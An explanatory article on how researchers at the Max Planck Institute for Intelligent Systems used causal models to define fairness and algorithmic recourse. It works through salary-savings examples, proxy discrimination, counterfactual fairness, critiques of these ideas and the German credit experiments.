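# Causal approaches to fairness and algorithmic recourse at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems

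## Background: fairness criteria, recourse and causal models

When a bank's statistical model rejects a loan application, the applicant may ask whether the decision was discriminatory, for example whether her gender influenced it in a way it should not have. She may also ask what she can do now to get the loan next time. Computer scientists study the first question as algorithmic fairness and the second as algorithmic recourse. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems (MPI-IS) in Tübingen, Germany, used causal models to study both. A causal model is an explicit set of assumptions about which facts in an applicant's life cause which others.

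### Fairness tests on recorded data

A protected attribute is a trait, such as gender or race, on which decisions should not discriminate. Hiding it from the model is a poor way to prevent discrimination. If a bank deletes gender and race from its data, for example, much of that information can still be inferred from first names, and a learning algorithm will use the connection if it helps prediction. Researchers therefore mostly test the model's decisions.

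One such test is demographic parity, which asks for the same approval rate in every group. With A for the protected attribute and Ŷ = 1 for an approval, it reads:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

In an invented example, 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay. A lender who approves 50 of each satisfies demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raised two objections to this test in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, both of which go back to earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. First, the lender can choose the 50 men carefully and the 50 women at random and still pass. Second, a lender who could predict repayment perfectly would fail the test by approving exactly the 60 men and 40 women who would repay.

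Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equalized odds instead. Let Y be the true outcome, with Y = 1 for repayment. The requirement is:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Among people who would repay, men and women must get loans at the same rate, and the same must hold among people who would default. The lender with perfect foresight now passes. An ordinary lender can pass too, but the men she approves may then repay at a different rate from the women she approves. Suppose she approves 80% of future repayers and 20% of future defaulters in both groups. She then approves 56 men, of whom 48 (86%) repay, and 44 women, of whom 32 (73%) repay.

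This problem is general, and the computer scientist Niki Kilbertus reviews it in his Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021). Calibration requires that a given prediction come true equally often in each group. It conflicts with equalized odds unless the groups have equal rates of repayment or the predictor makes no mistakes. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to estimate the risk that a defendant would reoffend, involved this conflict. Reporters at ProPublica objected that, among people who did not reoffend, black defendants had received worse scores than white ones. The company behind COMPAS answered that its scores were calibrated, and both claims could be true.

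Demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration are observational fairness criteria, meaning that they depend only on the joint distribution of the recorded variables and the prediction. Hardt and colleagues limited themselves to observational criteria because outsiders often have only the scores and outcomes, and going further requires causal assumptions or subjective interpretations of particular features. But they also showed that two processes most people would judge differently can generate exactly the same joint distribution, in which case no observational criterion can tell them apart. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) started from that result in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* and defined discrimination by causal paths instead.

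### Explanations and recourse

What about the applicant who wants the loan? Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that a lender should tell her something like this: she was refused on an income of £30,000, and with £45,000 she would have got the loan. A counterfactual explanation, in general, is the nearest set of feature values that would have received the favourable decision. If x^F stands for her actual features and h for the model, finding one is an optimisation problem:

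minimise dist(x, x^F) subject to h(x) = favourable

The proposal was written with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation in mind, and part of its appeal was legal. A lender can give customers such a statement without revealing the model's inner workings, which may be a trade secret and which few customers could understand anyway. Wachter and colleagues hoped it would help people understand a decision, contest it and get a different one in future.

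The proposal works well for understanding a decision, because the statement is only about the model. If somebody trusts a person more for being a Capricorn, it is true that they would trust that person less without the star sign, even though star signs have no effect on trustworthiness. Producing such an explanation requires no causal knowledge. The definition also holds every other variable constant while one changes, which causes problems for anyone who reads the explanation as advice.

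Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, took up the advice. By recourse they mean a person's ability to change the decision of a fixed model by altering inputs that she can act on. Their method searches for an action a that solves:

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1, with a in A(x)

Here x is her feature vector, f is the model and A(x) is the set of changes open to her. Her income can rise, her age cannot be changed, and she can gain a doctorate but not lose one. If the search proves that the problem has no solution, she has no recourse under the model. Otherwise, the lender can send her a list of solutions. One hypothetical list includes cutting her debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or opening both a savings account and a retirement account. Ustun and colleagues suggested attaching such lists to the notices that US law already requires lenders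 to send. These notices state the principal reason for a refusal but often give the applicant nothing to act on.

This clearly improves on an explanation alone, but the expression x + a still assumes that an action changes only the features the person acts on. In practice, a pay rise also affects the person's bank balance. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) therefore described an action as an intervention in a causal model, so that its effects on other features count as well. They illustrated this with a two-variable model small enough to work through by hand.

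### Salary and savings

The model has one arrow, from salary to savings, and two equations:

Salary := U₁

Savings := 0.3 × Salary + U₂

The arrow is the causal graph, a diagram that shows which variables directly cause which others. The graph and the equations together form a structural causal model. The sign ":=" marks an assignment, in which the right-hand side determines the left, so the equation can't be rearranged to conclude that savings determine salary. U₁ and U₂ are background variables, which are unobserved factors from outside the model. U₂ covers whatever makes one person save more than another on the same salary, such as thrift or low rent.

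The 30% figure and the population are both invented. In the accompanying simulation, salaries average $100,000 and U₂ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of $2,500. The two background variables are independent of each other. This assumption, called causal sufficiency, means that no unobserved common cause links the variables. It would fail if, for example, rich parents paid for a good degree that led to a higher salary and also added money to the account.

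Three kinds of question make sense in such a model. The literature calls them Pearl's causal hierarchy, after the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

An observational question is about how variables are associated, for example how much people with $36,000 in savings earn. In this simulation, they earn a little under $120,000 on average, since high savings are evidence of a high salary.

An interventional question is about the effects of a change imposed from outside. Suppose somebody adds or removes money until every account holds exactly $36,000. This intervention, written do(Savings = 36,000), replaces the equation for savings with that constant. The average salary is still $100,000, because savings do not affect salary in this model. An intervention on salary does change savings. Under do(Salary = 85,000), average savings are $25,500, and individual savings vary around that figure.

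A counterfactual question is about one individual. A particular person earns $75,000 and has saved $25,000. What would her savings be if she earned $85,000? Pearl's procedure takes three steps:

1. Abduction: infer her background variable from what is on record. At her salary the equation gives 0.3 × $75,000 = $22,500, and she has $25,000, so U₂ = $2,500.
2. Action: replace the salary equation with Salary := $85,000.
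3. Prediction: run the model forward with her own background variable, which gives 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000.

The answer is higher than the population's $25,500 because she saves more than most people on her salary, and the imagined case keeps that surplus. This result is a structural counterfactual, which is easy to confuse with a counterfactual explanation. A counterfactual explanation would have raised her salary and left her savings at $25,000. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera preferred to call such explanations "contrastive".

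A counterfactual describes what would have happened, but an applicant wants to know what will happen. The recourse papers use one calculation for both, on the assumption that the structural equations stay the same. The calculation also assumes that her $2,500 stays fixed when she gets her raise, which is a strong assumption because that number stands for everything the model leaves out.

### Why the individual case needs more knowledge

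Of the two calculations about a raise, only the one about a single person used abduction. For an intervention on the whole population, as Kilbertus notes, the background variables keep their ordinary distribution, so an analyst doesn't have to infer their values for any individual. Given the graph and causal sufficiency, the analyst can estimate average savings under do(Salary = 85,000) by averaging the savings of people who already earn $85,000. An experimenter could also assign salaries at random and measure the average. Neither method requires knowing exactly how U₂ enters the equation.

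For the individual it decides everything. Keep the equation as it is for salaries up to $80,000, and above that subtract the background variable:

Savings := 0.3 × Salary − U₂

U₂ is symmetric around zero, so subtracting it gives the same spread of savings as adding it. Both versions therefore produce the same recorded data and the same result in every possible experiment on the population. But the person with $25,000 would now have $25,500 − $2,500 = $23,000 at a salary of $85,000, so a raise of $10,000 would leave her with less in the bank. This could happen if people scrimp on a modest salary and spend freely on a comfortable one.

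De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, gives a medical example of two causal models that agree on all data and all experiments but disagree about an individual. Alice took a drug at dose 4 and scored 5 on a health scale. In both models, going from dose 4 to dose 6 raises the average patient's score by about 1.9. The first model adds a background variable to the score at every dose, which implies that Alice would have scored 6.9 at dose 6. The second flips the variable's sign above dose 5, which implies that she would have scored 12.6. No trial can settle which model is right, because Alice would have to take both doses with everything else equal. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) give another such pair of models in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026)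 states the general rule that answering a question at one level of the hierarchy requires information from that level or a higher one.

In 2000 the statistician Philip Dawid called such untestable statements "metaphysical" and wanted causal analysis to stop at interventions. De Lara agrees that they are untestable but keeps them, because harm and fairness to a person are ideas about individuals, so somebody has to choose a counterfactual assumption and should do so openly. That seems right, and it applies to the savings equation. Adding the background variable there assumes that people keep their rank, so that whoever saves more than her peers on one salary would do so on any other. This is a sensible guess about savers, but it can't be tested, and much of the work on causal recourse makes it.

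### The researchers

Most of this work came out of Bernhard Schölkopf's Empirical Inference department at MPI-IS. Isabel Valera's Probabilistic Learning Group, also at the institute, contributed to the recourse papers as well. Kilbertus, who split his doctorate between Tübingen and Cambridge, was first author of the 2017 paper on discrimination. One of his co-authors was Moritz Hardt, who was then at the University of California, Berkeley, and had co-written the equalized odds paper.

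Amir-Hossein Karimi, a doctoral student of Schölkopf and Valera, was first author of the paper that recast recourse as intervention. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' project page *Accountability and Recourse*, that paper appeared at a conference in March 2021, three months after its sequel on imperfect causal knowledge. Karimi shared first authorship of the sequel with Julius von Kügelgen, another doctoral student in the joint programme with Cambridge. Von Kügelgen then led *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, published in February 2022, which examines whether recourse itself can be unfair and so connects the applicant's two questions. Adrian Weller, who co-supervised von Kügelgen's doctorate, was a co-author.

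The group has since dispersed. Kilbertus is an assistant professor at the Technical University of Munich, according to the Munich Center for Machine Learning's page *Research Group Niki Kilbertus*. Valera is a full professor in Saarbrücken, according to Saarland University's page *Isabel Valera*. Karimi moved to Canada in September 2023 to become an assistant professor at the University of Waterloo. Von Kügelgen listed himself in 2026 as a postdoctoral researcher at ETH Zürich. Hardt, by contrast, joined MPI-IS part-time in July 2021, according to the institute's announcement *Social perspective on computer science at the center of research*, and now directs its department of Social Foundations of Computation.

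## When the influence of a protected attribute counts as discrimination

### Berkeley admissions and resolving variables

In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, accepted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate schools and 35% of the women. As Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) recount in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, the gap disappeared within individual departments, some of which accepted women at slightly higher rates than men. Women had applied more often to the departments that were hardest to get into.

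Kilbertus and colleagues based their first definition of discrimination on this case, following a commentary by Pearl. In their causal graph, gender influences the admission decision both directly and through department choice. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences in a way the analyst judges non-discriminatory. Department choice is a resolving variable if the analyst accepts gender's influence on it. A decision exhibits unresolved discrimination if a directed path runs from the protected attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable.

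If department choice is a resolving variable, only the direct effect of gender on admission counts as discrimination, and the departmental figures show little sign that this effect hurt women. If department choice is not resolving, the whole gap in admission rates counts as discrimination.

In his thesis, Kilbertus warns that treating only direct effects as discriminatory is "a strong normative statement", because some departments may have had discriminatory policies or been hostile to women. The same problem arises in lending. In *Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination* (2015), Bonchi, Hajian and colleagues imagine a bank that refuses applicants because their incomes are low, which is a legitimate reason. But if women earn less because they are women, Bonchi and colleagues want to detect the path from gender through income to refusal as discrimination.

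Whether gender's influence through department choice counts as discrimination seems to depend on whose conduct is being judged. An admissions committee that treats its own male and female applicants alike can fairly attribute a gap in overall admission rates to department choice. The same explanation is a weaker excuse for the university, which decides how many places each department offers and has some control over how departments treat women. The definition can be applied whether department choice is labelled a legitimate explanation or not, but it doesn't determine which label is right.

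### Why recorded data cannot settle the matter

Theorem 1 of the paper extends Hardt, Price and Srebro's result by showing that no observational criterion can, in general, detect unresolved discrimination. The proof uses two causal models. In both, the protected attribute A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the outcome Y is +1 or −1, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns a number into a probability.

- **Model 1:** A influences a feature X₁, which alone determines the chance of a good outcome, P(Y = 1) = σ(2X₁). A second feature is X₂ := X₁ − A.
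- **Model 2:** A influences the outcome directly, with P(Y = 1) = σ(2A). The features are X₂ := Y + noise and X₁ := A + X₂.

The distribution of X₁ in the first model is chosen so that both models produce identical data. For example, a person with A = 1, X₂ = 0.5 and X₁ = 1.5 has a σ(3) ≈ 95% chance of a good outcome in either model. The best possible score is also X₁ in both.

Suppose that X₁ is resolving. In Model 1, A influences the best score only through X₁, so there is no unresolved discrimination. In Model 2, the best score uses A and X₂, because X₁ adds no information to them. A therefore influences the score both directly and through Y and X₂, without passing through X₁, so there is unresolved discrimination. Any observational criterion must be wrong about one of the two models.

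A weakness of the example is that the score A + X₂ equals X₁ exactly in Model 2, so a lender who used X₁ instead would give everyone the same scores and satisfy the definition. The verdict therefore depends on how one draws the predictor as well as on how the world works.

The two models also match only because their numbers fit together exactly. Statisticians often assume that such coincidences don't occur. Under this assumption, called faithfulness, one could tell the two graphs apart from the data. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that such coincidences arise naturally when people design predictors, and that their own remedy for proxy discrimination deliberately creates one.

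### Proxy discrimination

The Berkeley analysis takes what the paper calls the skeptic viewpoint, which treats every path from the protected attribute to the decision as suspect unless a resolving variable lies on it. In an example from the thesis, an employer who may not discriminate by country of origin may still require language skills that depend on it. The benevolent viewpoint accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy variable, such as a name, that the analyst considers an improper basis for the decision. The choice matters most for variables that nobody has labeled, because a skeptic counts their influence as discrimination and a benevolent analyst does not.

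Proxies also make interventions easier to imagine. Suppose an employer rejects a pregnant woman, and she asks what would have happened if she had been a man. Kilbertus wonders whether we should picture her as born male, as perceived to be male during the hiring process, or as a pregnant man. Changing the name on her application, a proxy for her gender, avoids this ambiguity. Researchers have randomly assigned names to applications and found that those with typically white-sounding names received considerably more callbacks than those with African-American-sounding names. The experiment doesn't measure discrimination that applicants experienced earlier in life.

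Let R be the predictor's score and P the proxy. The predictor exhibits no proxy discrimination if, for all values p and p′,

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

where the P outside the brackets stands for probability. Setting the proxy to a different value must leave the distribution of scores unchanged. If the proxy influences none of the other features, it is enough to leave it out of the predictor. Otherwise its influence returns through them, and the predictor has to cancel it.

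The paper works this out for a linear model:

P := α_P A + N_P

X := α_X A + βP + N_X

R := λ_P P + λ_X X

N_P and N_X are background variables. P might describe an applicant's neighbourhood, and X might be a credit score that depends partly on it. Setting P to p and substituting for X gives

R = (λ_P + λ_X β)p + λ_X(α_X A + N_X)

Only the first term contains p, and it disappears if λ_P = −λ_X β. That leaves R = λ(X − βP), where the lender can choose λ freely to improve accuracy.

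To check this with invented numbers, let α_P = 2, α_X = 4, β = 3 and λ = 1, and take an applicant with A = 1 and N_X = 3. Her credit score is 7 + 3P.

| Score used | P set to 0 | P set to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| X alone | 7 | 19 |
| X − 3P | 7 | 7 |
| X − 4P | 7 | 3 |

If the score uses X alone, the neighbourhood P influences it even though P is not an input. Subtracting 3P from X removes this influence completely. A still influences the score directly, since someone with A = 0 and the same N_X would score 3, but the benevolent viewpoint allows direct influence.

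The last row shows what can happen if the lender estimates β by ordinary regression. Suppose half the applicants have A = 1, half have A = 0, and N_P has variance 1. The covariance of X and P is then 8 and the variance of P is 2, so regressing X on P gives a slope of 4. Because A raises both variables, the slope includes part of A's effect as well as the neighbourhood's. The "corrected" score therefore penalises people for a neighbourhood that raised their credit score.

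Ordinary regression gives the right answer if A has no influence on P or no direct influence on X. In this toy model the lender could also include A in the regression and recover the 3, but only because A is recorded and is the only common cause. In some non-linear models, the predictor can't cancel the proxy's influence. If the proxy multiplies the rest of the expression, the predictor can divide it out, but there may be no way to undo an expression like sin(e^(X₁P)).

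### Why the remedy may need the protected attribute

Removing unresolved discrimination is harder. With a resolving variable E in place of the proxy, the linear model becomes X := 4A + 3E + N_X. The predictor must remove A's direct influence on X but may keep the influence that passes through E. A predictor that uses only E and X can't separate the two influences. Ignoring X altogether removes the direct influence, but also discards the part of A's influence that reaches X through E. With access to A, the predictor can use X − 4A = 3E + N_X, which removes only the direct influence.

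This poses a difficulty for a bank that has deleted gender from its records to try to be fair. Kilbertus's thesis also develops cryptographic protocols for training fair models on encrypted sensitive data, which might ease this difficulty.

The 2017 paper contains no experiments. It supports its claims with definitions, proofs and linear examples like this one, all of which assume the causal graph is known.

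### Counterfactual fairness

In the same year Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, independently proposed a stricter criterion for individuals. A prediction is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | X = x, A = a)

The subscript A←a′ marks the prediction this person would have received in group a′. Computing it requires the abduction, action and prediction steps described earlier.

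Suppose a car insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so an insurer who ignores race overcharges them. In a linear version of this example, car preference is X = A + U, where A is race and U is aggressiveness. An insurer who knows race can compute X − A and charge for U alone. Fairness in this case requires using the protected attribute.

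Kusner and colleagues rejected a criterion based only on do(A = a) because it constrains an average, so it could be met even if half the population faced strong discrimination and the other half strong favouritism. The definition of proxy discrimination has the same weakness because it compares distributions across a population. The linear remedy avoids the problem, since X − βP stays the same for each person whatever value the proxy takes, but another predictor could satisfy the definition even if changing the proxy raised some people's scores and lowered others'.

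The stricter criterion rests on assumptions about individuals that no experiment can test, as Kusner and colleagues concede. Kilbertus and colleagues avoided committing to individual effects for a similar reason. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that researchers must also choose which counterfactual worlds to compare and what makes one close to ours. Researchers also disagree about whether the criterion is new. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) cites an earlier paper titled "Counterfactual fairness is basically demographic parity".

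Unlike the Tübingen paper, *Counterfactual Fairness* includes an experiment. Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year grades from a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They believed that race and sex biased both college grades and admission test scores, so they used neither directly. One of their fair models instead used the residuals, the part of each grade or score that race and sex did not predict. Its typical error was 0.918, about 5% higher than the 0.873 of a model that used all the variables. The claim that the fair model is fair depends on the causal graph they assumed.

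### Can sex be a node in a causal graph?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to the graphs themselves. An arrow from sex to department choice treats the two as separate things, linked by a mechanism that could be changed without altering the rest of the graph. This property, called modularity, implies that sex would keep its meaning and its other effects in a world where women and men applied to the same departments. They think instead that such application patterns, in which "math is a male-y thing", are part of what sex is as a social status.

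They compare sex with religion. If every Catholic gave up Sunday Mass for a Saturday service at a temple, then under a modular graph "Catholic" would still mean the same thing and have the same other effects. They also imagine a committee that rejects people with attached earlobes. This would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but without the special wrong of sex discrimination, because no wider set of social practices puts such people at a disadvantage. On this view, an analyst who isolates the direct effect of sex by removing all its indirect effects also removes what made the direct effect discriminatory.

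Kusner and colleagues had already defended treating race and sex as causes. They argued that an intervention on race is shorthand for a set of more specific interventions, each of which may be possible even if all of them together are not. One example is randomising the names on job applications, which changes the race an employer perceives. Kilbertus and colleagues made a similar case for intervening on proxies, which they separated from the protected attribute partly because nobody can run a trial that assigns people a race.

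Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend their objection to "the language of proxies" and to most interpretations of such name experiments. I think that goes too far as an objection to the measurement. Whatever race is, swapping the names on two identical applications shows whether a recruiter reacts to them. But explaining why the reaction is discrimination, and why a name is a proxy when a typeface isn't, requires an account of race as a social status. Unresolved discrimination and counterfactual fairness are more vulnerable to the objection, because applying either one requires knowing which effects come from the attribute itself. Kilbertus accepts in his thesis that the stability of concepts such as race and gender is a serious concern.

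### Who chooses the labels?

Kilbertus lets modellers and stakeholders choose the resolving and proxy variables, and the paper offers no procedure for settling disputes between them. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) defends causal modelling as a way to make explicit the assumptions behind intuitive notions of fairness. This helps because people can then argue about a particular arrow or label, though they may still disagree. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that experts may not agree on the graph either.

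US employment law partly answers this question. Yu, Park and Moon (2026) explain in *PopResume* that plaintiffs first show that a practice disadvantages a protected group, and the employer may then justify it with job-related criteria consistent with business necessity. This resembles the skeptic viewpoint because the employer has to argue that a variable is resolving.

### Hidden common causes

People may agree on every label and still have the wrong graph. In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when causal sufficiency fails. They returned to the law school data and assumed that race influences college grades and test scores, and that grades also influence scores. The fair predictor again uses only residuals. If an unobserved factor affects both grades and scores, the regression misestimates the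 effect of grades on scores, and the residual for the test score may still contain information about race.

Analysts can't determine the strength of this hidden factor from the data, so the 2019 paper sets an upper limit on it, expressed as the largest correlation p_max that the two background variables might have. The method finds the worst violation of counterfactual fairness within that limit. An analyst can also start from a violation she would find unacceptable, look up the correlation needed to produce it, and ask experts whether that much confounding is plausible.

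Even under strong confounding, the fairness of the causal predictors degraded less than that of standard predictors, whether or not the standard predictors used the protected attribute as an input. This is encouraging evidence that a slightly wrong causal model can be better than none. But the "true" model in these tests is the guessed one with correlated background variables added, so the method doesn't cover errors such as a missing or reversed causal arrow.

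### What causal fairness can cost

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) argue in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that even if the graph is right and everybody accepts the labels, the resulting decisions may still be bad for the people they were meant to help. They simulated 100,000 college applicants whose race affects their educational opportunities, which affect their academic preparation and test scores. The college sees only race and scores. Every fairness rule they tried led to a class with fewer eventual graduates and less diversity than some other policy the college could have chosen.

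They proved that, under mild conditions, this happens for almost every distribution of applicants under several causal definitions of fairness, including counterfactual fairness and its path-specific variants. These variants forbid influence along some paths and allow it along others, much as resolving variables do. The theorem does not cover proxy discrimination as Kilbertus and colleagues define it.

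In the simulation, counterfactual fairness forces the college to admit applicants by lottery. The rule requires that applicants with a given race and score have the same chance of admission as they would have had if their race were altered. The applicants with the highest chance could have had any score if their race were altered, so their chance would then be an average over all scores in the other group. That average can equal the highest chance only if applicants with every score in the other group have that chance. The same reasoning then applies in the other direction, so everyone has the same chance. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and age were unrelated to race, it could admit people by age alone and still satisfy the rule.

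An exception would arise if altering race shifted every test score by the same constant, because the college could then satisfy the rule by setting thresholds that differ by that constant. The linear remedies above rely on this assumption, as does Kusner and colleagues' use of residuals. Nilforoshan and colleagues think it would rarely hold in practice, because race affects scores in complicated ways. If so, the linear examples understate the drawbacks of causal fairness.

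The theorem of Nilforoshan and colleagues also assumes that decision makers judge a policy by its results, such as graduates and diversity, and differ only in how they weigh them. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself to reward expensive test preparation might accept worse results to avoid doing so. A similar theorem holds for ordinary equalized odds, which is not a causal definition. Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the constraints and choose the policy with the best expected consequences, including diversity. This still requires causal knowledge, but about the effects of decisions.

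### Later uses and replacements

The distinction between acceptable and unacceptable paths is still used in 2026. Yu and colleagues audited four language models and four vision-language models that score résumés. They divided the influence of a protected attribute into a business-necessity path, through education and work experience, and a redlining path, through name and address. The variables on these paths correspond closely to resolving and proxy variables, respectively, although the framework comes from later work by Plecko and Bareinboim. It sorts variables into broad groups, so an auditor doesn't need the complete graph. It also measures how much influence flows along each path, whereas the 2017 definitions give a yes or no.

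The audit used about 60,800 artificial résumés in five occupations, generated from US population statistics. Yu and colleagues found five patterns of discrimination that overall comparisons between groups had missed. Because they generated the résumés, they could control which attributes each one contained, which they could not have done with real applications. They describe their sorting of variables as one plausible choice among several. Someone who thinks unequal schooling is itself discriminatory would object to treating education as a business necessity, just as one might object to treating department choice at Berkeley as resolving.

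Other researchers have kept the idea of a proxy but dropped the causal graph. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) defines one variable as a proxy for another if, in some context, the other can be inferred from its value. The inference relies on background knowledge written in logic. If that knowledge doesn't mention the protected attribute, the test finds no proxies, so it is limited by the knowledge supplied to it.

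*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) proposes a regression test for insurers. The analyst fits a pricing model with and without race and checks whether the coefficients on non-traditional variables change. A change suggests that those variables were proxies for race. The paper links this test to New York rules that require insurers to identify variables that "cause differences in outcomes" for protected classes. A regression coefficient can't show that a variable causes such differences without further assumptions, for the same reason that the slope of 4 in the credit example was not the true effect of the neighbourhood.

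## Recourse as an intervention, with and without a known causal model

### The cheapest action

Take the woman in the salary model who earns $75,000 and has saved $25,000. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who meets this rule:

salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000

Her total is $200,000, so the bank turns her down. If salary had no effect on savings, she could make up the missing $25,000 by saving another $5,000 or by earning another $25,000. But people in this model save 30% of what they earn, so each extra dollar of salary adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 dollars to the total. A raise of $10,000 is enough, because it brings her savings to $28,000 and her total to $85,000 + $140,000 = $225,000.

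In their first recourse paper, Karimi and colleagues compared this raise with the nearest counterfactual explanation, in which she saves $5,000 more. They put the two changes on one scale by dividing each by the range of that feature in the population. On this scale, the extra savings are about twice as large a change as the raise. In dollars, the savings are the smaller change, and some people would find it easier to save $5,000 than to get a 13% raise, so the comparison depends heavily on how one measures effort.

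The general problem is to find a set of interventions A that solves:

minimise cost(A; x^F) subject to h(x^SCF) = favourable, x^SCF = S_A(S⁻¹(x^F)), A feasible

S stands for the structural equations and S_A for the same equations after the intervention. The formula for x^SCF, the applicant's structural counterfactual, expresses the three-step calculation in symbols, and S⁻¹ is the abduction step. Earlier recourse methods used x + a instead, which leaves out the intervention's side effects on other features.

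Proposition 3.1 of the paper gives the condition under which side effects can safely be ignored. A person who changes exactly the features that differ in the explanation is sure to end up with the explanation's values only if those features affect no others. Saving $5,000 meets this condition because nothing in the model depends on savings.

Side effects can help, as with the raise, but they can also hurt. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender who requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit. An applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5, so according to an explanation, she needs to earn 0.5 more. But if she spends half of any extra income, she needs to earn 1 more, and if she spends all of it, no raise is enough. She could hold her spending down while her income rises, but that also takes effort, which the explanation leaves out.

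Proposition 4.1 also shows that if acting on an explanation is feasible and works, the minimum-cost intervention has a cost no higher than that action's. This follows almost directly from the definition, since the search covers every feasible intervention, including that action. Like the rest of the paper, the proposition assumes that the analyst has the true causal model.

### What counts as an action

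An intervention of the form do(X = x) is "hard", meaning that it overrides the usual causes of X. This is often unrealistic. Suppose the woman gets a $5,000 raise and her family gives her $2,500. A hard intervention that sets her savings to $27,500 cancels the $1,500 she would have saved from the raise, and her total is only $217,500. An additive intervention adds the gift to what she would usually save, so her savings are $25,000 + $1,500 + $2,500 = $29,000, her total is $225,000, and she gets the loan.

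Both kinds of intervention are mathematically possible, so someone who understands the variable has to choose between them. An insulin injection, for example, can only be additive, because it doesn't switch off the body's own regulation.

The causal graph also separates two properties that earlier work treated as one. A feature is actionable if a person can change it directly, and mutable if it can change at all. A credit score is mutable but not actionable, since it responds to salary and savings but nobody can set it directly. Race is neither mutable nor actionable. Karimi and colleagues also rule out actions on anything upstream of an immutable feature, because such an action would imply that the feature could change.

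They left for later work the cases in which one real-world action changes several features at once, as when a new job raises a person's income and resets her length of employment.

### The German credit test

Karimi and colleagues tried the method on a standard dataset of German loan applicants, using four features. They treated gender as immutable and allowed age only to increase. Applicants could directly change the amount of credit they asked for, but the repayment period could change only as a result of changes to other features.

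One applicant was a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months. Under the older method, he would have had to wait six years. The easiest intervention was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which also shortened the repayment period to 22 months. By the paper's measure, this took 42% less effort.

Across 50 rejected applicants, actions from the older method required 39% more effort on average when the classifier was a logistic regression and 65% more when it was a decision tree. Proposition 4.1 implies that the older method can't require less effort, so the test could only show the size of the gap. The researchers measured this gap within a causal model whose graph they had assumed and whose equations they had fitted by linear regression. No applicant acted on the advice, so the test can't show whether it would have worked.

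### Why more data cannot guarantee recourse

In their paper on imperfect causal knowledge, Karimi and colleagues dropped the assumption that the analyst knows the equations. They began with a negative result, which they proved with two models. In both, U₁ and U₂ are fair coin flips that give 0 or 1, and U₃ is a whole number from 0 to K, with every value equally likely. Let K be 10. The equations are:

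X₁ := U₁

X₂ := X₁ × (1 − U₂)

X₃ := X₁ if X₁ ≠ X₂ and U₃ > 0

X₃ := X₂ if X₁ ≠ X₂ and U₃ = 0

X₃ := U₃ in Model A, or 10 − U₃ in Model B, if X₁ = X₂

The models differ only in the last line. Since 10 − U₃ has the same distribution as U₃, both models predict the same data and experimental results, as the two savings equations do.

Suppose a person has X₁ = 1, X₂ = 0 and X₃ = 0. Her X₁ and X₂ differ and her X₃ is 0, so U₃ must be 0 in both models. If she changes X₁ to 0, X₂ stays at 0, so X₁ and X₂ are now equal and the last line applies. Her X₃ is then 0 in Model A and 10 in Model B. If a lender approves anyone whose X₃ is at least 5, changing X₁ gets her approved in Model B but not in Model A.

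So an analyst who doesn't know the true equations can't, in general, guarantee recourse, whatever the amount or type of data. The exception is an action on features that affect no others, as in Proposition 3.1. Even knowing the true equations may not be enough, because someone who starts with X₃ = 1 could have any U₃ from 1 to 10, so neither model predicts her new X₃ exactly.

### Two ways to settle for probable success

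Karimi and colleagues responded with two methods that aim for a high chance of success. One assumes that each feature is an unknown function of its direct causes plus normally distributed noise:

X := f(direct causes of X) + U

To represent uncertainty about f, the method uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Once fitted to records, it gives a range of plausible values for f at each input. An applicant's own U is then uncertain as well, because it is the gap between her recorded value and an uncertain curve. The analyst combines both uncertainties to get a distribution over her features after the action, and looks for the cheapest action that satisfies:

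E[h(x^SCF)] ≥ 0.5 + γ × SD[h(x^SCF)]

Here h is a score between 0 and 1, the lender approves at 0.5, SD is the standard deviation, and γ sets a safety margin. For example, with γ = 2 and an SD of 0.1, the expected score has to reach 0.7.

The negative result still holds, because additive noise is the same untestable assumption as in the savings equation.

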